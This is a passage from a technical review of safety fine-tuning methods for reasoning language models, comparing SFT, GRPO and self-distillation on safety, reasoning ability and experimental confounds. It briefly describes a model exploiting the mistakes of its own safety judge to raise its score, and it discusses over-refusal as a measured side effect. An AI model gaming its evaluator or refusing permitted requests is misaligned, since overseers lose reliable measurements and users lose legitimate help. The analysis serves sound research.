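| Then SFT on SafeChain traces | 30.00 | 87.40 | 51.52 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but the average of the three ability scores fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the chat model's starting score. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average by about seven points. One example shows both the incomplete safety and the lost ability. When the researchers asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, the reasoning model worked it out. After SFT on SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

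The loss was much smaller on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by one point. Another DeepSeek R1 model had written the SafeChain traces, so Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety data reduce a model's ability less when they resemble what it already writes. But the same training also improved safety less, lowering the share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The traces may have changed this model less in every respect. The third model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points on GPQA without becoming any safer.

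### Distance from the original model

The conjecture resembles the current leading explanation of the safety tax. A teacher's traces contain text that the student would rarely generate. Learning to reproduce it moves the student further from its starting point, and some of that movement damages unrelated abilities. RL uses responses the model already produces, so it should need smaller changes.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this idea outside safety. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO on the same prompts, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO used only a reward for correct answers, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached, so that a lucky choice of settings would not favour either method. At similar performance on the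 new task, GRPO preserved nearly all of the older abilities and SFT did not. The difference was largest after training on mathematics.

The best predictor of the loss was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. To study this more closely, the researchers used a small image classifier that had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different models could be perfectly accurate.

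Suppose the original classifier, given an image of a 4, assigns probability 0.3 to "4", 0.1 to "0", 0.1 to "2" and 0.5 to odd digits. The nearest perfectly accurate model drops the odd digits and rescales the rest to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its KL divergence from the original is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. A model trained to answer "0" to every even image is equally accurate, but its divergence is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.30. SFT can lead to either model, depending on the labels. RL tends towards the first because it makes correct answers more likely in proportion to how often the model already gives them.

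In the classifier experiment, a quadratic curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both SFT and RL. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, a quadratic fit on the divergence explained 71%. These figures use the divergence in the opposite direction from the worked example, but both directions predicted forgetting well in the classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that RL reaches the nearest perfectly accurate model, though only for a yes-or-no reward and an idealized family of models.

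RL was not necessary for this benefit. The classifier forgot less with SFT than with RL when the SFT labels were calculated to be the closest correct ones. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off. On the chemistry questions, GRPO behaved like a simpler method that samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers. SimPO, a relative of DPO that used incorrect answers from another model, behaved like SFT. Learning from the model's own current responses therefore seems to matter more for preserving ability than learning from failures.

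It isn't obvious that all this carries over to safety. Lee and colleagues calculated that a model that usually complies with a harmful request has to move at least a certain distance to become safe, and RL can avoid only the movement beyond this minimum. Only safety experiments can show how much of the change then spreads to mathematics problems.

### SFT and RL on the STAR-1 prompts

*Beyond SFT* trained SFT and RL models on the same STAR-1 prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent on four benchmarks, with their average in the last column. AIME25 is the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

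| Model and training | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | | | | | |
| Before safety training | 49.24 | 92.00 | 46.30 | 30.52 | 54.5 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 46.53 | 86.80 | 39.64 | 29.38 | 50.6 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 47.85 | 90.75 | 41.67 | 27.86 | 52.0 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 48.48 | 91.05 | 42.60 | 28.64 | 52.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 47.54 | 91.80 | 46.88 | 31.87 | 54.5 |
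| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 49.68 | 92.30 | 49.53 | 32.14 | 55.9 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | | |
| Before safety training | 59.53 | 96.40 | 74.22 | 40.57 | 67.7 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 51.83 | 91.70 | 60.05 | 36.04 | 59.9 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 53.54 | 95.55 | 68.33 | 42.29 | 64.9 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 57.01 | 95.00 | 67.60 | 39.06 | 64.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59.79 | 95.50 | 74.69 | 42.55 | 68.1 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 58.33 | 96.40 | 75.16 | 44.11 | 68.5 |

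SFT on STAR-1 did not reduce ability on average. RL did slightly better, by 1.4 points on the DeepSeek model and 0.4 on Qwen3-8B, mostly because of AIME, where scores are noisy. On GPQA, RL left Qwen3-8B below both the SFT model and the original. The large losses came from other datasets. SFT on R2D-R1, for example, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by nearly eight points.

The results in *Beyond SFT* better support the claim that SFT on some datasets degrades reasoning than the paper's broader conclusion that SFT often does. Trace quality may partly explain the difference between datasets, but STAR-1 is also tiny. Five passes over it took about 20 updates, while a single pass over SafeChain took more than 150, so the SafeChain model had far more opportunity to drift.

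### Entropy at moments of reflection

*Beyond SFT* also looks for a mechanism, using the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. If the model gives probability $p_v$ to token $v$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

An entropy of 3 bits corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The researchers fed the same responses, all written by the original DeepSeek model, to the original, SFT and RL models and measured the entropy at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". These words often mark points where the reasoning could change direction.

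| Model | Harmful prompts (AttaQ) | Mathematics (AIME24) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.09 | 3.00 |

Both SFT and RL reduced the model's entropy, or uncertainty about what comes next, on harmful prompts. On mathematics, SFT reduced it from the equivalent of 8.7 equally likely options to 6.6, compared with 8 after RL. The paper interprets this as a sign that SFT makes the model explore fewer solutions to hard problems, which would explain a loss of reasoning ability.

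But the SFT model had no such loss on these problems. Its AIME24 accuracy was 46.88%, compared with 46.30% before training. Lower entropy can also mean that a model has become better at recognizing the right next step. The entropy measurements suggest that RL changed the model's behaviour on mathematics less than SFT did, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. However, this evidence is indirect, because two models can have equal entropy and still prefer different tokens.

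### GRPO's mixed record

RL has less of an advantage in other comparisons. Lee et al. and Chen et al. averaged accuracy on AIME24, MATH500, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table combines their results, in percent. The Qwen3-0.6B row comes from Lee et al., and the GRPO and Beacon results in the other rows come from Chen et al.

| Model | Before safety training | SFT on STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | GRPO | Beacon |
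|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | 41.69 | 43.97 | 45.7 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 74.62 | 77.18 | 75.70 | 78.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | 78.59 | 78.42 | 78.07 | 80.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 69.18 | 68.19 | 69.61 | 67.53 | 70.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.68 | 64.51 | 67.57 | 63.33 | 67.94 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO kept slightly more ability than ThinkSafe, which trains a model by SFT on its own refusals. On the two DeepSeek models, GRPO did worse than ThinkSafe and even worse than SFT on STAR-1. The 8-billion-parameter model declined on all four benchmarks after GRPO, and its AIME24 accuracy fell from 47.50% to 37.92%. GRPO samples from the current model, so such sampling is not enough to prevent safety training from reducing ability.

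The difference in rewards may be part of the explanation. In the correct-answer tasks that Shenfeld and colleagues used, the model had to keep reasoning well to earn the reward, whereas a model can earn the yes-or-no safety reward that Chen and colleagues describe by refusing without much thought. The 8-billion-parameter model's high over-refusal after GRPO also suggests that training changed its behaviour well beyond harmful requests.

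The apparent gains on Qwen3-8B are doubtful, because every form of safety training in the two papers raised the average, including SFT on direct refusals. Much of the increase comes from a starting GPQA score of 50.69%, which is below that of the smaller Qwen3-4B. *Beyond SFT* measured 59.53% for the same untrained model. With that score, the starting average would be 78.3%, and neither GRPO nor ThinkSafe would have changed it noticeably.

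The same problem affects Beacon, which combines GRPO with supervised refusals. Its 4.56-point gain on Qwen3-8B comes entirely from GPQA and GSM8K, where it scored 61.34% and 92.79%. Fu and colleagues measured 58.8% and 95.5% for the original model on these benchmarks. Safety training may have changed how the model formats its answers, and so how many the scoring program recognized, more than it improved the reasoning. DPO, GRPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT on STAR-1 all scored within a point of one another on this model.

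The TARS results are more favourable to RL. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* took the models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on GPQA, MATH500 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. GPT-4.1 mini judged 10 to 20 answers to each question. The GRPO model did better than the SFT and DPO models. Compared with the original chat model, it scored higher on GPQA and MATH500 and slightly lower on MMLU-Pro. All the models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and their accuracy was low.

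Two features of the experiment could explain this without any special property of RL. The much higher learning rate for SFT and DPO may have changed those models more than necessary, and GRPO's reward for completing harmless tasks directly encouraged useful answers.

### Coding

Few of the studies test coding, where any loss from safety training may differ from the loss in mathematics. Mou and colleagues, who added DPO to SFT on traces, tested Qwen2-7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Accuracy fell from 67.80% to 65.98% and then returned to 67.80% across the training stages. The drop is equivalent to three problems, so the preference stage had no visible effect.

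Fu and colleagues report the broadest coding results. They tested five Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The table averages their results over the five models and includes mathematics and science scores for comparison. OPSA is their version of on-policy self-distillation.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
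| None | 67.1 | 58.9 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 40.3 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 66.6 | 51.6 | 83.1 | 81.7 | 35.9 |
| ThinkSafe | 61.8 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 82.4 | 35.6 |
| OPSA | 70.5 | 59.6 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |

Which kind of SFT does more harm to coding ability depends on the test. ThinkSafe lost five points on HumanEval and gained one on MBPP, whereas SafeChain barely changed on HumanEval and lost seven points on MBPP. One model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 82.93% to 92.68% on HumanEval after SFT on SafeChain, a gain that is hard to attribute to safety data.

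Because of the scoring conditions, safety training might raise a model's coding score without making it a better programmer. The models wrote a single answer to each problem, with a penalty for repeating tokens. This penalty can disrupt code, which reuses the same names and symbols, so safety training that shortened a model's reasoning could raise its score. HumanEval also accounts for more than half of OPSA's overall ability lead over ThinkSafe, so that lead is less secure than it appears from the average. None of these coding results compares SFT with online RL.

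### Self-generated data and the strength of training

ThinkSafe and OPSA both try to reduce the safety tax by keeping the training signal close to the original model, without a reward. Lee and colleagues give a simple argument for why self-generated data should do little harm on harmless prompts. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the model's responses to a prompt that pass the safety filter, and let $s$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct. Then

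$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{filtered}}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[s]\right| \le 1 - \alpha$$

If the filter accepts 99% of the model's responses, the accuracy of the training data can differ from the model's own accuracy by at most one percentage point. This limit does not apply to training data generated by a teacher.

Their results broadly agree with this. ThinkSafe and SafeChain use the same prompts, but a stronger teacher wrote SafeChain's responses. Across seven models, ThinkSafe raised the average ability score by 1.1 points and SafeChain lowered it by 1.5. (The doubtful baseline for Qwen3-8B raises both figures equally.)

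In a more direct test, Lee and colleagues had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, each write a safety dataset, then trained each model on the other's. Both lost reasoning ability. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points and ended up well below the DeepSeek model that had written its data. Copying a weaker reasoner can't fully explain a drop below that reasoner's own level, so a mismatch between the models probably contributed.

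More predictable training data did not always preserve ability better, though. STAR-1's traces are far less predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than the model's own, which ThinkSafe uses, yet the model averaged 65.02% after SFT on STAR-1 and 64.39% after ThinkSafe, compared with 64.87% before training. STAR-1's small size may have offset the mismatch.

The strength of training mattered at least as much as the source of the data. When Lee and colleagues used LoRA, ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-0.6B's MATH500 score by only one point. When Fu and colleagues updated all the weights, the same model's score fell 13 points, from 75.7% to 62.3%. The model also became much safer, giving harmful responses to 19% of prompts rather than 37%. The bound on the filtered data doesn't cover this kind of damage, because it describes the training target and not how the rest of the model changes during training.

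A low safety tax is therefore impressive only if the model has become safer. SafePath, another method that Lee and colleagues tested, trains the model to begin its reasoning with a short reminder to consider safety first and leaves the rest of the trace alone. With so little text to imitate, the seven models gained 0.4 points in average ability, but their average safety error fell by only about half a point. Training on short traces can also reduce ability, as the direct refusals in *Safety Tax* did, if the traces replace reasoning instead of adding a cue to it. Removing the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals lowered the average ability of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B from 67.6% to 64.1%.

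Another way to bring training data closer to a model's own style is to have the model restate reference answers in its own words before SFT. Lee and colleagues point out that this needs a safe reference answer for every harmful prompt, which ThinkSafe's refusal instruction makes unnecessary.

### On-policy data without a reward

OPSA kept more ability than ThinkSafe on four of the five benchmarks in the table above and had a better overall safety score on all five models. It avoided nearly all of the loss on GPQA but lost 2.4 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on MATH500. Most of the loss was in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose MATH500 score fell from 75.7% to 64.1%.

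Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to the tokens it concentrates on. On 500 harmful prompts, they compared the original Qwen3-0.6B with a copy that had a safety instruction. The two differed most in the first ten tokens of the response, with the difference fading after about thirty, and they also differed strongly at words that begin compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here". OPSA concentrates on these tokens because its loss is near zero wherever the student and teacher already agree, whereas ThinkSafe's SFT loss covers every token of a complete refusal.

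This is a plausible explanation for why OPSA disturbs other abilities less, but OPSA and ThinkSafe differed in more than the source of their responses. OPSA learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, while ThinkSafe learned from one sampled token at a time. OPSA also used a better safety instruction and a separate instruction for harmless prompts.

Lee and colleagues provide a useful check on Qwen3-0.6B because one of their variants matches the original model's full probabilities on harmless prompts while using fixed responses. The table compares that variant with their online methods and includes data generation in the hours.

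| Training | Ability | Safety error | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 43.97 | 29.65 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with full probabilities | 45.5 | 26.4 | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 45.7 | 28.9 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 45.7 | 37.0 | 21.3 |

Matching the full probabilities removed nearly all of ThinkSafe's disadvantage in ability. This model kept its original mathematics and science scores without a reward or fresh sampling. In RL, a KL penalty can also help preserve ability. Removing Beacon's KL penalty on harmless prompts lowered its average ability by 0.7 points.

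*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy and off-policy training with the same teacher and no reward. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned safety during pretraining but was otherwise weak, scoring only 5.3% on GSM8K. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary language model of the same size. In the on-policy version, the student wrote the responses and the teacher supplied token probabilities, while in the off-policy version the teacher did both. Both versions included SFT on general instructions to preserve the student's abilities.

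The on-policy student averaged 48.2% on four ability benchmarks and the off-policy student 46.5%. Three quarters of that gap came from a test of common sense. On GSM8K the scores were 30.7% and 29.6%, too close to show much about mathematics. The two versions also measured KL divergence in opposite directions, so they differed in more than the source of the responses. After a later round of SFT on GSM8K, the average attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 5.2% for the on-policy student and from 0.3% to 15.5% for the off-policy one. Learning safety on-policy may therefore help more with keeping a model safe through later mathematics training than with preserving its mathematics ability during safety training.

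Several methods preserved ability without a reward, which is fairly strong evidence that reward is not essential. The evidence that on-policy data is essential is weaker. GRPO used such data and still damaged the DeepSeek models, while SFT on fixed responses did little harm when the responses or the loss kept the model close to its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues separated reward from on-policy data most cleanly by training a second model on the outputs of an RL-trained one. The safety studies did not run that test, which would involve training a model with SFT on a GRPO model's safe responses and comparing the two models at equal safety.

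## Extra compute, extra data and other confounds

Every open experiment changes something else along with the training method. Five are most relevant to the choice between recipes: SaRO (Mou and colleagues), TARS (*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*), the STAR-1 comparison in *Beyond SFT*, ThinkSafe (Lee and colleagues), and Beacon (Chen and colleagues). The first row of the table lists what each one held equal between the two methods.

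| | SaRO | TARS | Beyond SFT | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods compared | SFT; SFT then DPO | SFT; GRPO | SFT; REINFORCE++ | SFT on own refusals; GRPO | ThinkSafe; GRPO plus SFT |
| Starting checkpoint | No, DPO continues from the SFT model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts | No, DPO adds 580 harmful queries and some ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of responses | No, DPO adds more than 13,786 samples | Yes, eight per prompt per pass | No | No, one and eight per prompt | No, Beacon adds eight rollouts per prompt |
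| Training compute | No | Roughly | No match shown | No, 3 and 21 hours | No match shown |
| Source of responses | Mostly GPT-4o for both | No, R1 and the model itself | No, R1 and the model itself | Nearly, a frozen copy and the current model | Partly, Beacon uses both kinds |
| Reward information | No, DPO adds safety labels | No, only GRPO uses the reward | No, only RL uses the reward model | Nearly, Llama Guard 3 for both | No, only Beacon uses a reward model |
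| Tuning effort | One setting per stage | Extra settings tried for SFT | One setting each | Same settings for both | Filter tuned for Beacon |
| Over-refusal test | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### Added data

SaRO's preference stage lowered attack success considerably, but it also added new training text. SFT used 10,505 examples, and the two rounds of DPO added 13,786 safety samples and some ordinary helpfulness preferences. Much of the reasoning in the safety samples again came from GPT-4o. These samples cover only 580 queries, so they added few new harmful requests but a lot of new text about how to handle them.

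Some of that text might have helped however it was used in training. Training another model by SFT on the preferred responses alone would test this, but Mou and colleagues report no such model. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar control for *STAIR*, where more SFT did not help and DPO did. This result makes it less likely that extra text explains all of SaRO's gain, though the data and models were different.

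A rerun by Lee and colleagues suggests how much the amount of data can matter. They had compared ThinkSafe, which used the roughly 40,000 prompts of SafeChain, with SafePath, the method based on a short safety reminder, which used 400 examples. On Qwen3-8B, the safety error was 4.50% for ThinkSafe and 20.65% for SafePath. When they retrained SafePath on ThinkSafe's prompts, its error fell to 11.50%, so the difference in data accounted for more than half of the original 16-point gap. But quantity alone is not enough, since SFT on SafeChain's own traces used the same number of prompts and left the model less safe than before training.

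### Equal numbers of responses in TARS

TARS gave SFT and GRPO eight responses per prompt on each of three passes, or 24 in total, but the responses differed in quality. Suppose R1 answers a harmful prompt unsafely in two of its eight attempts. SFT uses the same eight responses on every pass, so a quarter of the responses the model imitates for that prompt are unsafe. GRPO penalizes an equally unsafe starting model for its unsafe rollouts, and by the third pass the model may produce none.

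The source of the training responses also differs, since R1 wrote the SFT responses while the RL model learned from its own. A model might learn better from its own writing or from rewards, and this comparison changes both at once. When the researchers reran SFT with the eight highest-scoring of sixteen R1 traces, they improved the quality of the data, but R1 was still its source.

### Reward information and refusal in *Beyond SFT*

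*Beyond SFT* used the same STAR-1 prompts for SFT and RL, which the paper presents as isolating the effect of the training method. But the RL model also learned from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, larger than the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model being trained, and so received information from that reward model's preference training that the SFT model did not. The SFT model was trained on R1's traces, filtered by GPT-4o, which the RL model lacked. The two models therefore differed in outside help as well as training method, and RL's small lead could be due to a good reward model as easily as a good algorithm.

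The amount of RL training is also unclear. SFT made five passes over 1,000 examples, while RL ran for "500 episodes". If an episode is a single response, as it often is in work on RL, the model generated 500 responses. If it is a pass over all the prompts, the model generated at least 500,000.

Refusing more requests raises a model's AIR-Bench score, so without an over-refusal test, extra caution could explain RL's lead there (0.66 to SFT's 0.59 on the DeepSeek model). The SFT model could close that gap by randomly refusing 17% of the requests it had been answering, since $(0.66 - 0.59)/(1 - 0.59)$ is about 0.17. If it did the same with harmless requests, it would refuse about 40 more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, an increase that would easily show up in a single run.

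### Tuning effort

Results for SFT on STAR-1 vary so much between papers that the training settings must matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues, who built the dataset, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on it, the model averaged 93% safe responses. When Lee and colleagues trained the same model on the same data, it gave harmful responses to half of their test prompts. The two groups used different tests, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

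Lee and colleagues trained all their models with LoRA but otherwise kept the baselines' original settings. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so the STAR-1 model may have had too little training. Its low over-refusal rate also suggests this. It refused 2.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Sun and colleagues measured 30% for the same model and dataset. ThinkSafe's lead over STAR-1 is therefore partly due to the weakness of this version of STAR-1.

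Chen and colleagues tuned Beacon more than the methods they compared it with. They tried four values for the share of rollouts that Beacon's filter keeps and chose 75% because it gave the best safety and reasoning results on three Qwen3 models. They seem to have measured those results on the same benchmarks as the main comparison. With only four values to choose from, this tuning probably added little to Beacon's large safety lead, but it could account for more of the small differences in reasoning.

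### Judges that also shape the training

A model trained and evaluated with the same safety judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, in which case its score improves more than its behaviour does. Mou and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 both to filter GPT-4o's responses and to evaluate the trained models. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 for filtering, evaluation and the GRPO reward.

This overlap should favour GRPO over ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe uses the classifier only to discard responses, and this removed under 5% of Qwen3-0.6B's refusals, so the classifier had little influence on what the model learned. GRPO trains the model towards anything that raises the classifier's score, including responses the classifier scores too highly by mistake. ThinkSafe's model was still safer, so the overlap doesn't explain its lead.

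Replacing the filter with WildGuard changed ThinkSafe's safety error by less than one point on each of seven models. But Llama Guard 3 judged both versions, so this test could not reveal harmful answers that Llama Guard 3 consistently misses. Beacon has less overlap between training and evaluation because its rewards come from another model, ArmoRM. Some overlap remains because Llama Guard 3 also filtered the refusals that Beacon imitates.

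Chen and colleagues did change the judge for Qwen3-8B. The table shows the safety error, in percent, for five of the methods they tested. SafeKey trains on STAR-1 with an added component that strengthens safety signals inside the model.

| Training | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-6 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon | 1.88 | 2.10 | 1.94 |
| ThinkSafe | 4.50 | 5.31 | 4.89 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 15.44 | 17.31 | 16.54 |
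| GRPO | 15.52 | 16.45 | 16.78 |
| SafeKey | 17.33 | 16.98 | 16.58 |

Beacon and ThinkSafe are far ahead under all three judges, but the order of the other three changes with each judge, so this experiment can't rank plain GRPO against SFT on STAR-1. Chen and colleagues don't say how many annotators they used or how many responses the annotators read. Checking every response would have been a large job, since the four safety tests contain over 3,000 prompts per model.

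The judges also scored reasoning, where Beacon's lead is much less secure. Beacon averaged 80.64% under the usual scoring, nearly two points ahead of the next method. The human annotators gave it an average of 80.73%, compared with 80.31% for SFT on SafeChain and 80.23% for SFT on direct refusals.

### Reused baselines

Most of the baseline results in the Beacon paper appear to come directly from Lee and colleagues. For each of four models, both papers report results for the untrained model and six supervised methods, including ThinkSafe. Of the 224 benchmark scores they share, 223 are identical and one differs by 0.01. Because the models generate their answers by random sampling, a rerun would almost never reproduce so many figures. Both papers also give Qwen3-8B a harmful-response rate of 36.42% on WildJailbreak after SFT on SafeChain, which is impossible because 36.42% of 2,000 prompts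 is 728.4 prompts.

Chen and colleagues don't state whether they reran these baselines. They describe nearly the same test procedure as Lee and colleagues, so reusing the figures is defensible, but any unnoticed difference between the two groups' setups would look like a difference between methods. The comparison of Beacon with plain GRPO is safer in this respect because both rows are new. It is also unclear where the baseline responses judged by GPT-6 and the human annotators came from. Chen and colleagues must have retrained those models or used released ones, yet the Llama Guard scores beside the new judgements are still the old figures.

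Some of the new figures are also odd. AIME24 has 30 problems, with eight answers to each, so every score should be a multiple of about 0.42 points. The GRPO scores fit this pattern, but none of Beacon's four scores does. The row for SFT followed by GRPO has the same problem on AIME24, and its three harmful-response rates don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts. Averaging over several runs could explain these figures, but then some rows would be averages and others single runs, which would make small differences between them harder to interpret.

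### The missing control

None of the five experiments includes a control that uses the same reward and compute as the RL run but trains by SFT on the model's own best responses. Such a control would be simple to build. For each prompt, the developer would sample eight responses from the starting model, score them with the reward and keep the best one if its score is high enough. The developer would then train the model on the kept responses with SFT and repeat the cycle until the total compute matches that of the RL run.

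If this control model beat SFT on a teacher's traces, the advantage would come from training on its own responses, from the reward, or from both. If GRPO then beat the control, the most likely reason would be that GRPO also makes bad responses less probable, since the two would share a reward, a source of responses and a compute budget. Comparing the control with a version that samples only once, before training, would show whether fresh responses matter. If the control matched GRPO, a developer could get the same safety from ordinary SFT with a good filter.

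Parts of this control already exist. The TARS rerun selected responses with the right reward, but R1 had written them. Lee and colleagues trained on the model's own unsteered responses, but their filter was too strict because it kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. If the model answers a prompt safely 20% of the time, that prompt has a 0.03% chance of passing the filter, but an 83% chance of getting at least one safe response in eight samples.

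On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues needed 0.45 hours to generate one response per prompt and 2.6 hours for SFT. Generating eight responses per prompt would take about 3.6 hours, so one full round of generation and SFT would take 6.2 hours. Three rounds would fit into the 21.3 hours that GRPO used, leaving more than two hours for scoring.

Like GRPO, this control would work poorly on prompts that the model almost always answers unsafely, so the comparison would remain fair. But it would be less useful for deciding whether a developer should use a teacher or a refusal instruction for those prompts.

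### Sampling noise

Some of the reported differences are too small to distinguish from chance. If a model gives harmful responses to a share $p$ of $n$ test prompts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that share, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 prompts and a 10% attack success rate, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. On AIME24, each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, and the standard error at 50% accuracy is about 9 points.

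Most of these papers sample several answers to each mathematics problem, which helps only with part of the noise. Let $v$ be the variance of the model's success rates across problems, and let $w$ be the average variance between its answers to the same problem. With $k$ answers per problem,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{v + w/k}{n}}$$

If the model has a 50% chance of solving each AIME24 problem, $v$ is zero and $w$ is 0.25. Averaging eight answers per problem then reduces the standard error from 9.1 points to 3.2, and averaging 64 reduces it to 1.1. If the model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, $v$ is 0.25 and $w$ is zero, so the standard error stays at 9.1 however many answers it gives. Real models fall between these two cases. The AIME24 scores in *Beyond SFT* are consistent with 64 answers per problem, so most of their remaining uncertainty comes from the choice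 of 30 problems.

A paired test can remove much of that uncertainty from a comparison. An unusually hard set of problems lowers the scores of both models, and looking at the differences problem by problem cancels the shared effect. For harmful prompts, let $b$ be the number on which only the first model fails and $c$ the number on which only the second fails. The standard error of the difference between their failure rates is

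$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose one model fails on 60 of 400 prompts and the other on 40, a gap of 5 points. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error is 2.3 points, and the gap is just over twice that. But if both models fail on the same 35 prompts, the first fails alone on 25 ($b$) and the second fails alone on 5 ($c$). The paired standard error is then 1.3 points, and the gap is nearly four times that. The paired calculation requires both models' results on each prompt, so it cannot be done from average scores alone.

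The next table therefore uses unpaired standard errors, which are usually too large. All figures are in percentage points. As a rule of thumb, a gap of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Comparison | Test | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaRO on Qwen2-7B, before and after DPO | WildJailbreak (2,000 prompts) | 13.9 | 1.3 |
| SaRO on Qwen2-7B, before and after DPO | Over-refusal (250 prompts) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
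| TARS, SFT and GRPO | GCG (400 prompts) | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| TARS, SFT and GRPO | PAIR (400 prompts) | 20 to 25 | about 2.5 |
| ThinkSafe and GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B | Safety error (four tests) | 7.4 | at most 1.5 |
| ThinkSafe and Beacon on Qwen3-8B | Safety error (four tests) | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| *Beyond SFT*, SFT and RL on the DeepSeek model | AIME24 (30 problems) | 2.7 | up to 13 |
| GRPO and Beacon on Qwen3-8B | AIME24 (30 problems) | 1.4 | up to 11 |

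The main safety gaps are all much larger than chance in the choice of test prompts would produce. The AIME24 gaps are each less than one problem, and even a paired test would be unlikely to make them convincing.

*Beyond SFT*'s safety results are mixed. RL's lead of 0.07 on AIR-Bench would reach two standard errors with about 400 prompts, little more than one for each of the 314 risks the benchmark covers. Its lead of 0.02 on AttaQ could need as many as 3,500 questions to reach the same threshold. AttaQ's scores are continuous and probably vary less than yes-or-no results, so the number needed may be much lower, but the AttaQ lead is still the weaker of the two.

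These standard errors do not include variation between training runs. A second run with a different random order of examples would produce a slightly different model, and most published comparisons seem to use one run per method. TARS is a partial exception because the researchers trained each method on five mixtures of prompts, and GRPO's advantage did not depend on a single model.

The WildGuard test gives a rough idea of how much results can vary between runs. Changing the filter left almost all of ThinkSafe's training data eligible, so the result was close to a repeat run. The average reasoning score still changed by up to 1.3 points, with the largest change on the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Beacon's lead over ThinkSafe in average reasoning is less than 1.3 points on three of its four models. Safety errors changed by at most one point, which is less than Beacon's 2.6-point lead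 over ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B and much less than ThinkSafe's 7.4-point lead over GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B.
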